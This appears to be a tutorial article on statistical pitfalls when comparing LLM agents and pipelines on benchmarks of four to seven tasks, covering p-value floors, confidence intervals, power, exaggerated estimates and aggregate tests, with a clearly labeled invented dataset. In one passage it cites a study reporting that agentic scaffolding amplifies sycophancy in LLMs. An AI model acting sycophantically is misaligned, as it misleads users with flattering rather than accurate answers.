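# Small benchmark samples and significance claims in comparisons of LLM agents and pipelines

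## What is counted when two LLM methods are compared

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text. Many researchers now build larger systems around these models, such as agents and pipelines. An agent lets the model act over many steps, for instance by editing files and running code, while a pipeline passes the work through a fixed series of model calls. Researchers who propose a new agent or pipeline normally have to show that it beats a baseline, which may be an older system or the same model without the new parts. "Method" here means the model together with its prompts, its tools and the program that runs them. A change to any of these can change the score.

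The two methods attempt a benchmark, which is a named set of problems, called tasks, with a fixed way of scoring. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real issues from software repositories, and tests check whether an agent's patch resolves each one. A run is one attempt by one method at one task.

Some comparisons cover several benchmarks but take only four to seven tasks from each, and support their main claim with an aggregate p-value, which is computed from the results of all the benchmarks together. Readers need to know what was counted before they can judge this p-value.

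### Benchmarks, tasks and runs

The size of a comparison depends on the number of benchmarks, the number of tasks in each, and the number of runs per task. Papers often combine these into one "n". The word "task" adds to the confusion because some authors use it for a single problem and others for a whole benchmark ("the coding task").

The phrase "n = 5 per task" can mean five different problems from each benchmark, each attempted once, or five repeated runs of one problem. Five different problems give a little evidence about other problems of the same kind, although chance affects the result of each single attempt. Repeated runs show how much chance affects results on that one problem, but not what would happen on another.

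Runs can be mistaken for tasks even when a study is described carefully. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether a short statement of values in an agent's instruction file changes the programs it writes. The first of the six rows in its results table is labeled "ALE-Bench", the name of a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The row covers one contest problem, on which the agent made ten independent runs under each set of values. A reader who took the ten runs for ten ALE-Bench problems would think the study contains evidence about ALE-Bench that it does not. The scorer also tried each finished program on 150 test cases, which make the score of one run more precise but add neither runs nor tasks.

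A large N can mislead in the same way. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) gives N = 210 in its abstract for an experiment on teams of LLMs. The experiment ran five team configurations once on each of 42 tasks, so any comparison between two configurations rests on 42 tasks.

Other studies divide their effort differently. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) covers ten benchmarks with three runs on one fixed task set per benchmark, and acknowledges in its limitations section that this leaves variation across task samples unmeasured. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on a single machine-learning task. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) compares human raters with agent judges, and its small per-task counts of 3 to 10 are numbers of people.

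A statistical test has a unit of analysis, the thing it treats as one independent observation. Five tasks with ten runs each yield fifty results, but the ten runs on an easy task will mostly succeed together, so the results are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about which method is better on new tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) states the rule: "The unit of inference is the task, not the seed", where a seed is one of three repeated runs. It averages the three runs within each task before comparing the methods. *AgentRewind* (2026) also averages runs within each task first, so its sample size is 82 tasks regardless of how many times each configuration ran.

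### The statistical terms

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. For scores from repeated runs of one method under the same settings, it is called the run-to-run standard deviation.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as a method's mean score. It describes how much that mean would move if someone repeated the study with a fresh sample of tasks. For tasks scored as pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where s̄ is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks:

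SE = √( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n )

One of Miller's fictional models solves 65.5% of the 5,000 questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, which gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. It is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives the fictional model an interval on MATH of about 64.2% to 66.8%. For three successes out of five, the same formula gives 17% to 103%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to rely on this. According to the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, CLT-based methods usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised benchmarks.

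The null hypothesis is the assumption that a test is designed to challenge, here that the two methods do not differ. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

A permutation test illustrates the definition. Liang and colleagues compared "openness" values with no values on the contest problem, using ten final scores from each condition. They shuffled the condition labels among the twenty scores 10,000 times and recomputed the difference in means each time. If the values made no difference, the real labels would be equivalent to another random shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference, in either direction, at least as large as the real one. It was 0.006, or about 60 of the 10,000 shuffles.

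The significance level is the threshold that researchers choose in advance, by convention 0.05. A result with a p-value below it counts as "statistically significant", but a p-value above it leaves the matter open and does not show that the methods are equal. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) gives an example from 48 software-repair tasks. The best-scoring agent cost $170.78 to run, and a rival that solved seven fewer tasks (14.6 percentage points) cost $34.16. The difference in their scores was not statistically significant in a paired test corrected for the many pairs of agents compared. Srinivasan and Menzies call such pairs "unresolved" and warn against reading them as equivalent. A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study lacked power, which is the probability of finding a significant difference when a real one of a stated size exists.

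In a paired comparison, both methods attempt the same tasks, and the analysis uses the difference on each task. This removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. In Miller's fictional MATH results, the two models differ by 2.5 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.0 point if the analyst treats the two sets of answers as unrelated and 0.7 if the analyst pairs them, given a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs.

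When two methods are run on the same tasks and each task is scored pass or fail, a task that both solve or both fail does not favour either method. The evidence about which is better comes from the discordant pairs, the tasks that one method solves and the other does not. A small study can have very few of these.

### Why the samples are small

Money is the reason authors give most readily. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the fees model providers charged for evaluations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs many agents on shared benchmarks. The costs below are for one agent to run once through a whole benchmark.

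| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one pass | Highest cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CoreBench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 |

The medians add up to roughly $800 per agent. The whole leaderboard cost about $40,000 for only one run per configuration, and HAL had already saved money by using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

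Prices for newer models are similar. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) reports that one attempt at each of 75 healthcare tasks cost $120 with GPT-6-sol and $354 with Opus-5.5, or about $1.60 and $4.70 a task. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) puts the median cost of a run between $0.44 and $2.47 for four of the leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks carried out in a computer terminal. Some benchmarks cost far more. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in *EarlyEval* (2026), which also notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes how rising evaluation prices strain small academic groups, especially when a study needs several models or benchmarks.

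Cost only partly explains small samples. At the per-task prices from HealthAgentBench and Terminal-Bench, running two methods once each on 34 tasks would cost about $30 to $320. That is not much for a research project, even if doubled to cover twice as many tasks. Cost is a better explanation when runs are long, there are many baselines, or tasks need their own hardware. One pass over *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents do machine-learning research, can cost over $300 in model fees plus an estimated $360 in GPU time.

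Cost is another reason people run each task only once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses one run per model, as the earlier OSWorld did. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests two reasons for OSWorld's choice: a pass could cost thousands of dollars, and with more than 300 independent tasks the luck of individual attempts should largely average out. The second reason is sensible for 300 tasks but does not justify a single run per task on a benchmark of five.

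Then there are benchmarks that simply do not have many tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, list the number of executed tasks in benchmarks where agents carry out research from start to finish:

| Benchmark | Tasks |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 |
| MLRC-Bench | 7 |
| MLAgentBench | 13 |
| MLGym-Bench | 13 |
| PaperBench | 20 |
| LMR-Bench | 23 |
| FIRE-Bench | 40 |

RE-Bench has seven tasks, so the only way to get more data from it is to repeat runs. The way FIRE-Bench was built helps explain why these benchmarks stay small. Each task comes from a published study whose central finding the agent has to rediscover. Wang and colleagues needed studies with public data, a clear and checkable result, and experiments that finish within 24 hours on modest hardware. About 50 candidates reached the final manual review for the core set, and 30 passed.

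Small counts can also come from the way researchers divide or combine tasks. DSBench has 72 data-science tasks, but *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) uses 64 of them to train a three-agent pipeline and six to evaluate it. Harbor-Index has 82 tasks drawn from many source benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) could not use it in some analyses because too few tasks came from each source, and its model of differences between benchmarks had to include any source with at least three tasks.

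### How often papers test for significance

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed an LLM benchmark, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To select the articles, the team started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts check and code what remained.

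The share that ran a significance test may be even lower, because the 16.0% also includes articles with error bars but no test. The review stops at 2024 and covers papers that present benchmarks, and papers that propose new agents may differ. But the figure is consistent with Miller's description of a field that reports results with a "highest number is best" mentality, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 overview of the available statistical tools, still finds their adoption uneven. A paper that reports any p-value does more than many others, which is perhaps one reason readers accept the p-value without asking what it tests.

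Published studies come close to the pattern of a few tasks per benchmark and one overall p-value, but don't quite match it. In the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues, the 42 tasks fall into seven categories of six, from coding to ethics, and each main contrast gets one p-value over all 42. The categories belong to one collection with one scoring procedure, so they are not separate benchmarks. Three LLMs propose answers and a panel of other LLMs picks the best. A team of three different models won 81.0% of its comparisons with a single-model baseline, while a team of three copies of one model won 51.2%. The p-value for the difference was about 8 × 10^-15. The different-models team did better on 38 tasks and tied on four, an effect large enough that detecting it does not require a sensitive test. The p-value does not account for the choice of scoring method, however. When judges who had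 taken no part in the selection scored the answers, the different-models team's win rate fell from 81.0% to 61.1%.

Liang and colleagues report an aggregate p-value over their six tasks and a p-value for each task. In the comparison of "openness" with no values, the aggregate p-value is below 0.001, while two of the six per-task p-values are below 0.05. *InnoGym* (2025) compares agent frameworks with paired tests over ten tasks and attributes some of its non-significant differences to the small number of tasks. These individual cases don't show how common the full pattern is.

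### An invented data set

The following numbers are invented. A new method and a baseline are each run once on every task in six benchmarks, A to F, and each run either solves its task or fails.

| Benchmark (invented) | Tasks | Only new method solves | Only baseline solves | Both solve | Neither solves | New method, total | Baseline, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
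| B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 34 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 22 | 13 |

The invented study has six benchmarks with four to seven tasks each, and one run per method per task. The new method solves 22 of the 34 tasks (65%) and the baseline solves 13 (38%). The invented paper's headline result, "significant overall, p = 0.035", comes from an exact paired test on the 15 discordant pairs.

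## What four to seven cases can and cannot show

The invented paper's p-value of 0.035 comes from 15 discordant pairs spread over six benchmarks. Each benchmark provides much less evidence on its own. Benchmarks A, B and C have only four or five tasks each, so the exact paired test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 on any of them, even if the new method solves every task and the baseline solves none.

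### The smallest p-value a design can produce

The exact paired test, also called the sign test or the exact McNemar test, uses only the discordant pairs. If the methods are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one. The two-sided p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the discordant pairs did, in either direction.

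With n tasks, the most uneven result is n discordant pairs that all favour the same method. The chance that n fair coins all land the same way is 2/2^n, so this is the smallest possible p-value. It is 0.125 for four tasks, 0.0625 for five, 0.031 for six and 0.016 for seven. A comparison on four or five tasks therefore cannot produce a p-value below 0.05. A comparison on six tasks can, but only if one method solves all six and the other solves none. With seven tasks, the p-value can still be below 0.05 if there is one tie, because six wins and no losses give 0.031, but six wins and one loss give 0.125.

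Here is the test applied to each invented benchmark:

| Benchmark (invented) | Tasks | Wins for new method | Wins for baseline | Exact p-value | Smallest p-value possible with this many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.031 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.016 |
| F | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |

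No benchmark gives a p-value of 0.05 or lower, including E, where the new method solves six of the seven tasks and the baseline solves one. The methods have the same result on two of E's tasks, one that both solve and one that both fail, which leaves five discordant pairs. Five discordant pairs can't give a p-value below 0.0625, however many tasks the benchmark has.

The same limit applies when tasks have numerical scores and the analyst uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size before comparing the positive ones with the negative ones. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied LLMs that tidy up code reconstructed from a compiled program. Before collecting any data, Asjad committed to a decision rule requiring p < 0.05 from a signed-rank test on five pairs. The smallest p-value possible with five pairs is 0.0625,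 so no effect, however large, could have met the rule. Asjad reported this as a defect in the plan and extended the study, first to 12 functions and then to every function available.

Other tests can give smaller p-values from the same data. A paired t-test on benchmark E of the invented data, with each task scored +1, 0 or −1, gives p = 0.008. The t-test's p-value has no fixed lower limit because the test assumes that the average difference behaves as if the individual differences followed a bell curve. The seven differences here are all 0 or 1, so they don't follow one.

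A less drastic alternative is the mid-p version of the McNemar test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it for pass/fail comparisons with 15 to 100 tasks, based on simulations. For benchmark E it gives a p-value of 0.031. But if five pairs are discordant and the methods are equally good, one method will win all five in 6.25% of studies, so calling that result significant means accepting a false-positive rate above the nominal 5%. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 tasks, a cutoff Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by the simulations.

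A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, also gives 0.031 on E. It is defensible if the researchers chose it before seeing the results and would have treated a worse score the same as no change. So seven invented tasks yield a p-value of 0.0625, 0.031 or 0.008 depending on the test, and a reader who sees a significant result from five tasks should check which test produced it.

Repeated runs set a different limit on the p-value. Suppose two methods are each run n times independently, on the same task or on a whole benchmark, and each run gets a numerical score. A rank test, such as the Mann–Whitney test, ranks all 2n scores together. If the methods do not differ, all C(2n, n) ways of dividing the ranks between them are equally likely, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. Only two of these separate the methods completely, one in each direction, so the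 smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/C(2n, n).

| n | Paired test on n tasks | Rank test on two groups of n runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |

Four runs per method can therefore reach significance where four tasks cannot, but only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The next most extreme ordering gives a p-value of 0.057. A significant result from four runs on one task is evidence about that task only.

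### How uncertain one score is

The score of a single method is also very uncertain. If a method solves five of five tasks, the usual normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. This wrongly implies that five tasks are enough to determine the method's success rate exactly.

If a method solves five of five tasks, the 95% Clopper-Pearson exact interval for its true success rate runs from 48% to 100%. The interval contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. Its lower end is the rate θ at which θ⁵ = 0.025, so a method that solves 48% of such tasks in the long run would solve all five about once in every 40 sets of five.

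The Wilson interval is an approximate alternative that starts from the normal curve but uses the standard error implied by each candidate success rate, instead of the one estimated from the data. With s̄ for the share solved, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96, its ends are:

( s̄ + z²/2n ± (z/2n) √( 4n s̄(1 − s̄) + z² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

A Bayesian interval needs a prior, a distribution of beliefs before the test about the success rate. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution after S successes in n tasks is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

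| Method | Five of five solved | Three of five solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 100% to 100% | 17% to 103% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 48% to 100% | 15% to 95% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 23% to 88% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 54% to 99.6% | 22% to 88% |

The last three intervals are all too wide for a reader to tell a mediocre method from an excellent one after three successes in five cases.

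A method with a true success rate of 90% will solve every task on a five-task benchmark in 59% of studies. In those studies the normal formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true rate. Across all possible scores, its "95%" interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 99% for the exact interval. Coverage differs at other true rates, and it changes in jumps because five tasks allow only six possible scores.

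*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova) measured this more generally by simulation. The authors drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes, 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, and repeated the experiment five times. Intervals from the normal formula fell well short of their stated coverage at the small sizes, and even with 100 tasks the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

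The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results with replacement and recomputes the score thousands of times, also did badly. Resamples contain only observed results, so if a method solved five of five tasks, every resample also shows five of five. The exact interval erred in the other direction and was wider than necessary. For a single score, the three authors recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian one.

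The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution that those intervals assume. When the authors repeated the simulations with other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as high as that of the normal formula. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well, so the case against the normal formula does not depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

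The best interval for paired comparisons is less settled. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two methods' results, after finding that the non-Bayesian intervals it tested had coverage far below the intended level on small samples. Arawjo found that an interval by Bonett and Price, which adjusts the normal formula for small counts, had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian interval and ran much faster. But Arawjo's simulations start at 15 tasks, so they don't show which interval is better for five.

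Both studies show that bootstrap intervals can be unreliable with small samples. In Arawjo's simulations, no bootstrap interval for paired pass/fail data reached its stated coverage, even with 100 tasks. One question in Asjad's study was whether the LLM used the type hints in the decompiler's variable names. On the first five textbook functions, the estimated benefit was 0.060 on a similarity scale, with a bootstrap 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.132. The interval excluded zero, although the planned test could not have been significant. On all 25 functions, the estimate was −0.005, and the interval, from −0.052 to 0.039, included zero.

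### How likely a small study is to find a real difference

The smallest attainable p-value shows only whether a significant result is possible. The probability of getting one is the study's power, which depends on how large the true difference is.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared versions of an AI code-review pipeline on eight programs, only slightly more cases than in the studies discussed here. Each program had a planted defect, and Kwon ran each version three times per program. An early draft treated the smallest attainable p-value, 2/256 or 0.0078, as a statement about power. After a critical review of the draft, Kwon separated the two and calculated the power properly.

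One comparison in that study shows how little eight cases can show. A version that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, against 14 of 24 for a version that reviewed it once. A test that treated each version's 24 runs as independent gave p = 0.017. When Kwon compared the versions program by program, the two-pass version did better on five programs and tied on the other three. That gives p = 0.0625, the same as benchmark E in the invented data, and Kwon did not claim a difference.

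To calculate power for pass/fail tasks, suppose that the new method is so much better that it wins each task with probability 0.9. It solves the task and the baseline fails. The answer then depends on what happens on the remaining 10% of tasks:

| Tasks | Results that are significant | Power if the other 10% are losses | Power if the other 10% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | None | 0% | 0% |
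| 6 | 6 wins | 53% | 53% |
| 7 | 7 wins, or 6 wins and a tie | 48% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 wins, or at least 6 wins and the rest ties | 43% | 96% |

If the new method wins each task with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses, a study with seven tasks reaches significance only when the method wins all seven, which has a probability of 0.9^7, or 48%. Power falls slightly between six tasks and eight, because a single loss still prevents significance and each extra task adds another chance of one. Kwon assumes, more favourably, that the new version never loses. With eight cases, power is then 96% when the probability of a win is 0.9, but 55% when it is 0.7 and 14% when it is 0.5.

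Part of the problem is that an exact test on so few cases has a false-positive rate below the nominal 5%. If all eight of Kwon's cases were discordant, only eight wins or eight losses would be significant, since seven wins and one loss give p = 0.070. The actual false-positive rate would then be 0.8%, about a sixth of the nominal rate, and the test would have less power than one that used the full 5%.

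A win probability of 0.9 is very high. In the invented data, the new method wins 12 of 34 tasks (35%), loses 3 (9%) and ties on the rest. Few researchers would consider that overall gain of 26 percentage points small, but if those were the true rates on some benchmark, only about 0.8% of studies using seven of its tasks would get a significant result.

The calculation is different when the cases are repeated runs with numerical scores. The usual yardstick is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For two groups of n independent runs with the same run-to-run standard deviation, the normal approximation puts it at:

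minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) run-to-run standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. This formula assumes that the researchers already know the standard deviation. When they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need a t-test and a larger gap:

| Runs per method | Gap needed, known standard deviation | Gap needed, estimated standard deviation |
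|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Gaps are measured in run-to-run standard deviations. For example, if scores from identical runs of a method have a standard deviation of 5 points, four runs per method will reliably detect a gap of about 12 points but will often miss a gap of 5. How much real agents vary between runs has to be measured.

Researchers in neighbouring fields faced this problem before LLM agents existed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how the number of training runs affects error rates in deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, concluded that studies with too little statistical power were common in natural language processing.

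### Exaggerated gains and wrong signs

A study with low power can easily miss a real effect. Its significant results can also mislead readers. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed that significant results from noisy studies tend to overstate the true effect and sometimes point in the wrong direction.

Suppose that a new method alone solves 20% of tasks and the old method alone solves 10%, so the true gain in success rate is 10 percentage points. On seven tasks, the standard error of the estimated gain is √((0.30 − 0.10²)/7), or about 20 points, which is realistic for one small benchmark.

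Under the normal approximation, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 39 points (1.96 standard errors) from zero. The true gain is 10 points, so every significant estimate either is at least about four times the true gain or has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin describe such a design by its power, its Type S (sign) error rate, and its exaggeration ratio. The Type S error rate is the share of significant results that have the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect.

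With D for the true effect, s for the standard error and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the power and the Type S error rate are:

power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)

Type S error rate = Φ(−D/s − 1.96) / power

The exaggeration ratio is easiest to compute by simulation, though a closed formula exists for the normal case. *Intro To retrodesign*, the guide to a software package for these calculations, works through an effect of half a standard error, the same ratio as in the present example, where the effect is 10 points and the standard error is 20. The power is 7.9%, 8.8% of significant results have the wrong sign, and significant estimates are on average 4.8 times too large. A typical significant result in the present example would therefore be a gain of about 48 points.

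The next table keeps the standard error at 20 points and varies the true gain:

| True gain | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 20 points | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
| 40 points | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 times |
| 56 points | 80% | practically none | 1.1 times |

Exaggerated effect estimates become a problem as soon as power drops below about 50%, as it does in most comparisons on four to seven tasks. Wrong signs are a serious concern only when power is below about 10%.

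The exact test is stricter here than the normal approximation. On seven pass/fail tasks, a significant gain requires at least six wins and no losses, so the smallest significant gain is 86 points. On six tasks it is 100. In the example with 20% wins and 10% losses, about three in 10,000 seven-task studies would reach significance. These would overstate the 10-point gain by a factor of at least 8.6, although a smaller share of them (about 1.5%) would have the wrong sign than under the normal approximation.

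These figures depend on the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin insist that the value assumed for it come from outside the study, because a significant estimate from a small study is probably inflated and would make the design look better than it was. For an LLM agent, gains from similar changes on larger benchmarks would be a sensible starting point. Published gains may be inflated too, so a range of values is worth trying.

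Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents appeared to have more daughters than other parents (56% against 48%, p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, statistically significant estimates from a survey like this would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

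Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these quantities help little in designing studies or interpreting results. (Type M, for magnitude, is Gelman and Carlin's term for exaggeration.) To warn about inflated estimates, Lakens and colleagues prefer the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant, or an estimate corrected for the bias. For errors of sign, they recommend testing against the smallest effect worth caring about instead of against zero.

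For a handful of tasks, the critical effect size is the simpler summary. It requires no guess about the true effect, and "only a gain of at least 86 points could have been significant" is easy to understand. But it does not indicate how far a reader should discount a significant result, which requires some assumption about the true effect. Both sides accept that estimates selected for being significant are too large on average, but they disagree about which summary is most helpful.

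Selecting results by p-value biases the reported gains upward. If an author highlights the one benchmark out of six with the smallest p-value, readers should expect that gain to shrink in a larger study. Reporting the gain on every benchmark, significant or not, gives estimates that are noisy but not systematically too high.

In Asjad's study, two significant results lost significance as the sample grew. The benefit from type hints was 0.054 (p = 0.021) at 12 textbook functions and −0.005 (p = 0.65) at 25. On a separate set of newly written functions, the same benefit fell from 0.031 (p = 0.034) at 12 to 0.019 (p = 0.123) at 20. Neither result tested a main hypothesis, and neither would have survived a correction for the six comparisons Asjad made, so both may have been chance findings. A reader of a single small study cannot tell a chance finding from an exaggerated estimate of a real effect.

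### What a non-significant result leaves open

If a seven-task benchmark would miss a 26-point gain more than 99% of the time, a non-significant result on it is hardly evidence against such a gain, because that result would be expected whether or not the gain was real.

A confidence interval shows uncertainty that a p-value leaves out. On benchmark D of the invented data, the new method wins one task and the baseline wins two, which gives a p-value of 1. The exact 95% interval for the new method's share of wins, among tasks where the two differ, runs from 1% to 91%. The data are compatible with the new method being far worse or far better than the baseline, so the p-value of 1 is not strong evidence that the methods are equal.

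On benchmark E the new method wins all five discordant pairs, so the interval for its share of wins is 48% to 100%, the same as for a single score of five out of five. This interval only just includes 50%, the share expected if the methods were equally good. The results on D and E are both "not significant", but E gives some evidence for the new method, while D gives almost no information.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) handles a result of this kind well. Its main analysis compared 1,200 observations in each of two conditions and found a difference of 12.8 percentage points. A secondary analysis tested for a ceiling effect by computing a correlation across only six models, and found r = −0.16 with p = 0.77. The 95% interval ran from about −0.85 to +0.70, which covers nearly every correlation of interest. The paper reports this result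 as inconclusive and notes that detecting even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models. Kwon likewise argues that the design with eight code-review cases could not have revealed a medium-sized effect, so failing to see one does not show that it is absent.

To argue that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. With four to seven tasks, the interval is far too wide to fit within any margin a reader would accept.

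### When a few cases are enough

Small studies can still detect very large effects. For 80% power with six tasks, the new method needs about a 96% chance of winning each one. With seven tasks, it needs a 97% chance if the tasks it doesn't win are losses, or 88% if they are ties. The new method must therefore solve almost every task while the baseline fails almost all of them.

A baseline without web access will fail nearly every task that depends on today's news, and a new method that can search may solve most of them. Six or seven tasks could demonstrate such a difference, although a reader might not have doubted it. Agent papers more often compare two capable systems that both solve a fair share of the tasks, so they tie on many of them.

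Numerical scores can make a small study more informative, because they show differences that pass/fail scoring hides. If four runs of a new method on an optimisation problem all score between 80 and 85, and four runs of the baseline all score between 50 and 60, the rank test gives its minimum p-value of 0.029. The gap between the two groups is also much larger than the spread within either one. There is little reason to doubt that the new method is better on that problem, provided the runs were independent and the researchers did not pick the problem after seeing the scores.

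A handful of cases can also be enough when the claim is narrower. One verified solution shows that a method can solve a problem, and no p-value is needed. If a new method solves each of five tasks in ten runs out of ten while the baseline never solves any of them, the difference on those five tasks is almost certainly not due to chance. But the study still has only five cases for judging whether the new method would also win on a sixth task.

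## What a single p-value over all benchmarks tests

The invented paper reports p = 0.035 for all six invented benchmarks together, although none of them gives a significant result on its own. This can happen because weak evidence from several benchmarks can add up. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, imagines comparing two algorithms on a thousand data sets, with one winning every time but never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of those wins, but it is very unlikely to explain all of them.

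The aggregate p-value depends heavily on how the analyst combines the benchmarks. The table below shows the results of seven tests on the invented data. "Gain" means the new method's success rate on a benchmark minus the baseline's. All p-values are two-sided.

| Test | Unit of analysis | Null hypothesis | p-value (invented data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled exact McNemar test | Task | No difference on any benchmark | 0.035 |
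| Largest-gain test | Task, within each benchmark | No difference on any benchmark | 0.0625 |
| Paired t-test on the gains | Benchmark | The average gain is zero | 0.084 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the gains | Benchmark | The gains are symmetric around zero | 0.094 |
| Sign test on the gains | Benchmark | Each method is equally likely to win a benchmark | 0.22 |
| Fisher's combination of p-values | Task, within each benchmark | No difference on any benchmark | 0.86 |
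| Stouffer's combination of p-values | Task, within each benchmark | No difference on any benchmark | 1 |

### Pooling all the tasks

The invented paper ignored the boundaries between benchmarks and applied the exact McNemar test to all 34 tasks at once. If the new method wins b discordant pairs and the baseline wins a smaller number c, the p-value is

p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses)

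Here b is 12 and c is 3. Of the 32,768 possible sequences of 15 tosses, 576 have at least 12 heads, so p = 2 × 576/32,768 = 0.035.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided form of this test to check whether a cheaper version of an LLM has lost accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the two versions are equally accurate on every benchmark, and the alternative is that the cheaper one is worse on at least one. A null hypothesis of no difference between methods on any benchmark is called the global null hypothesis.

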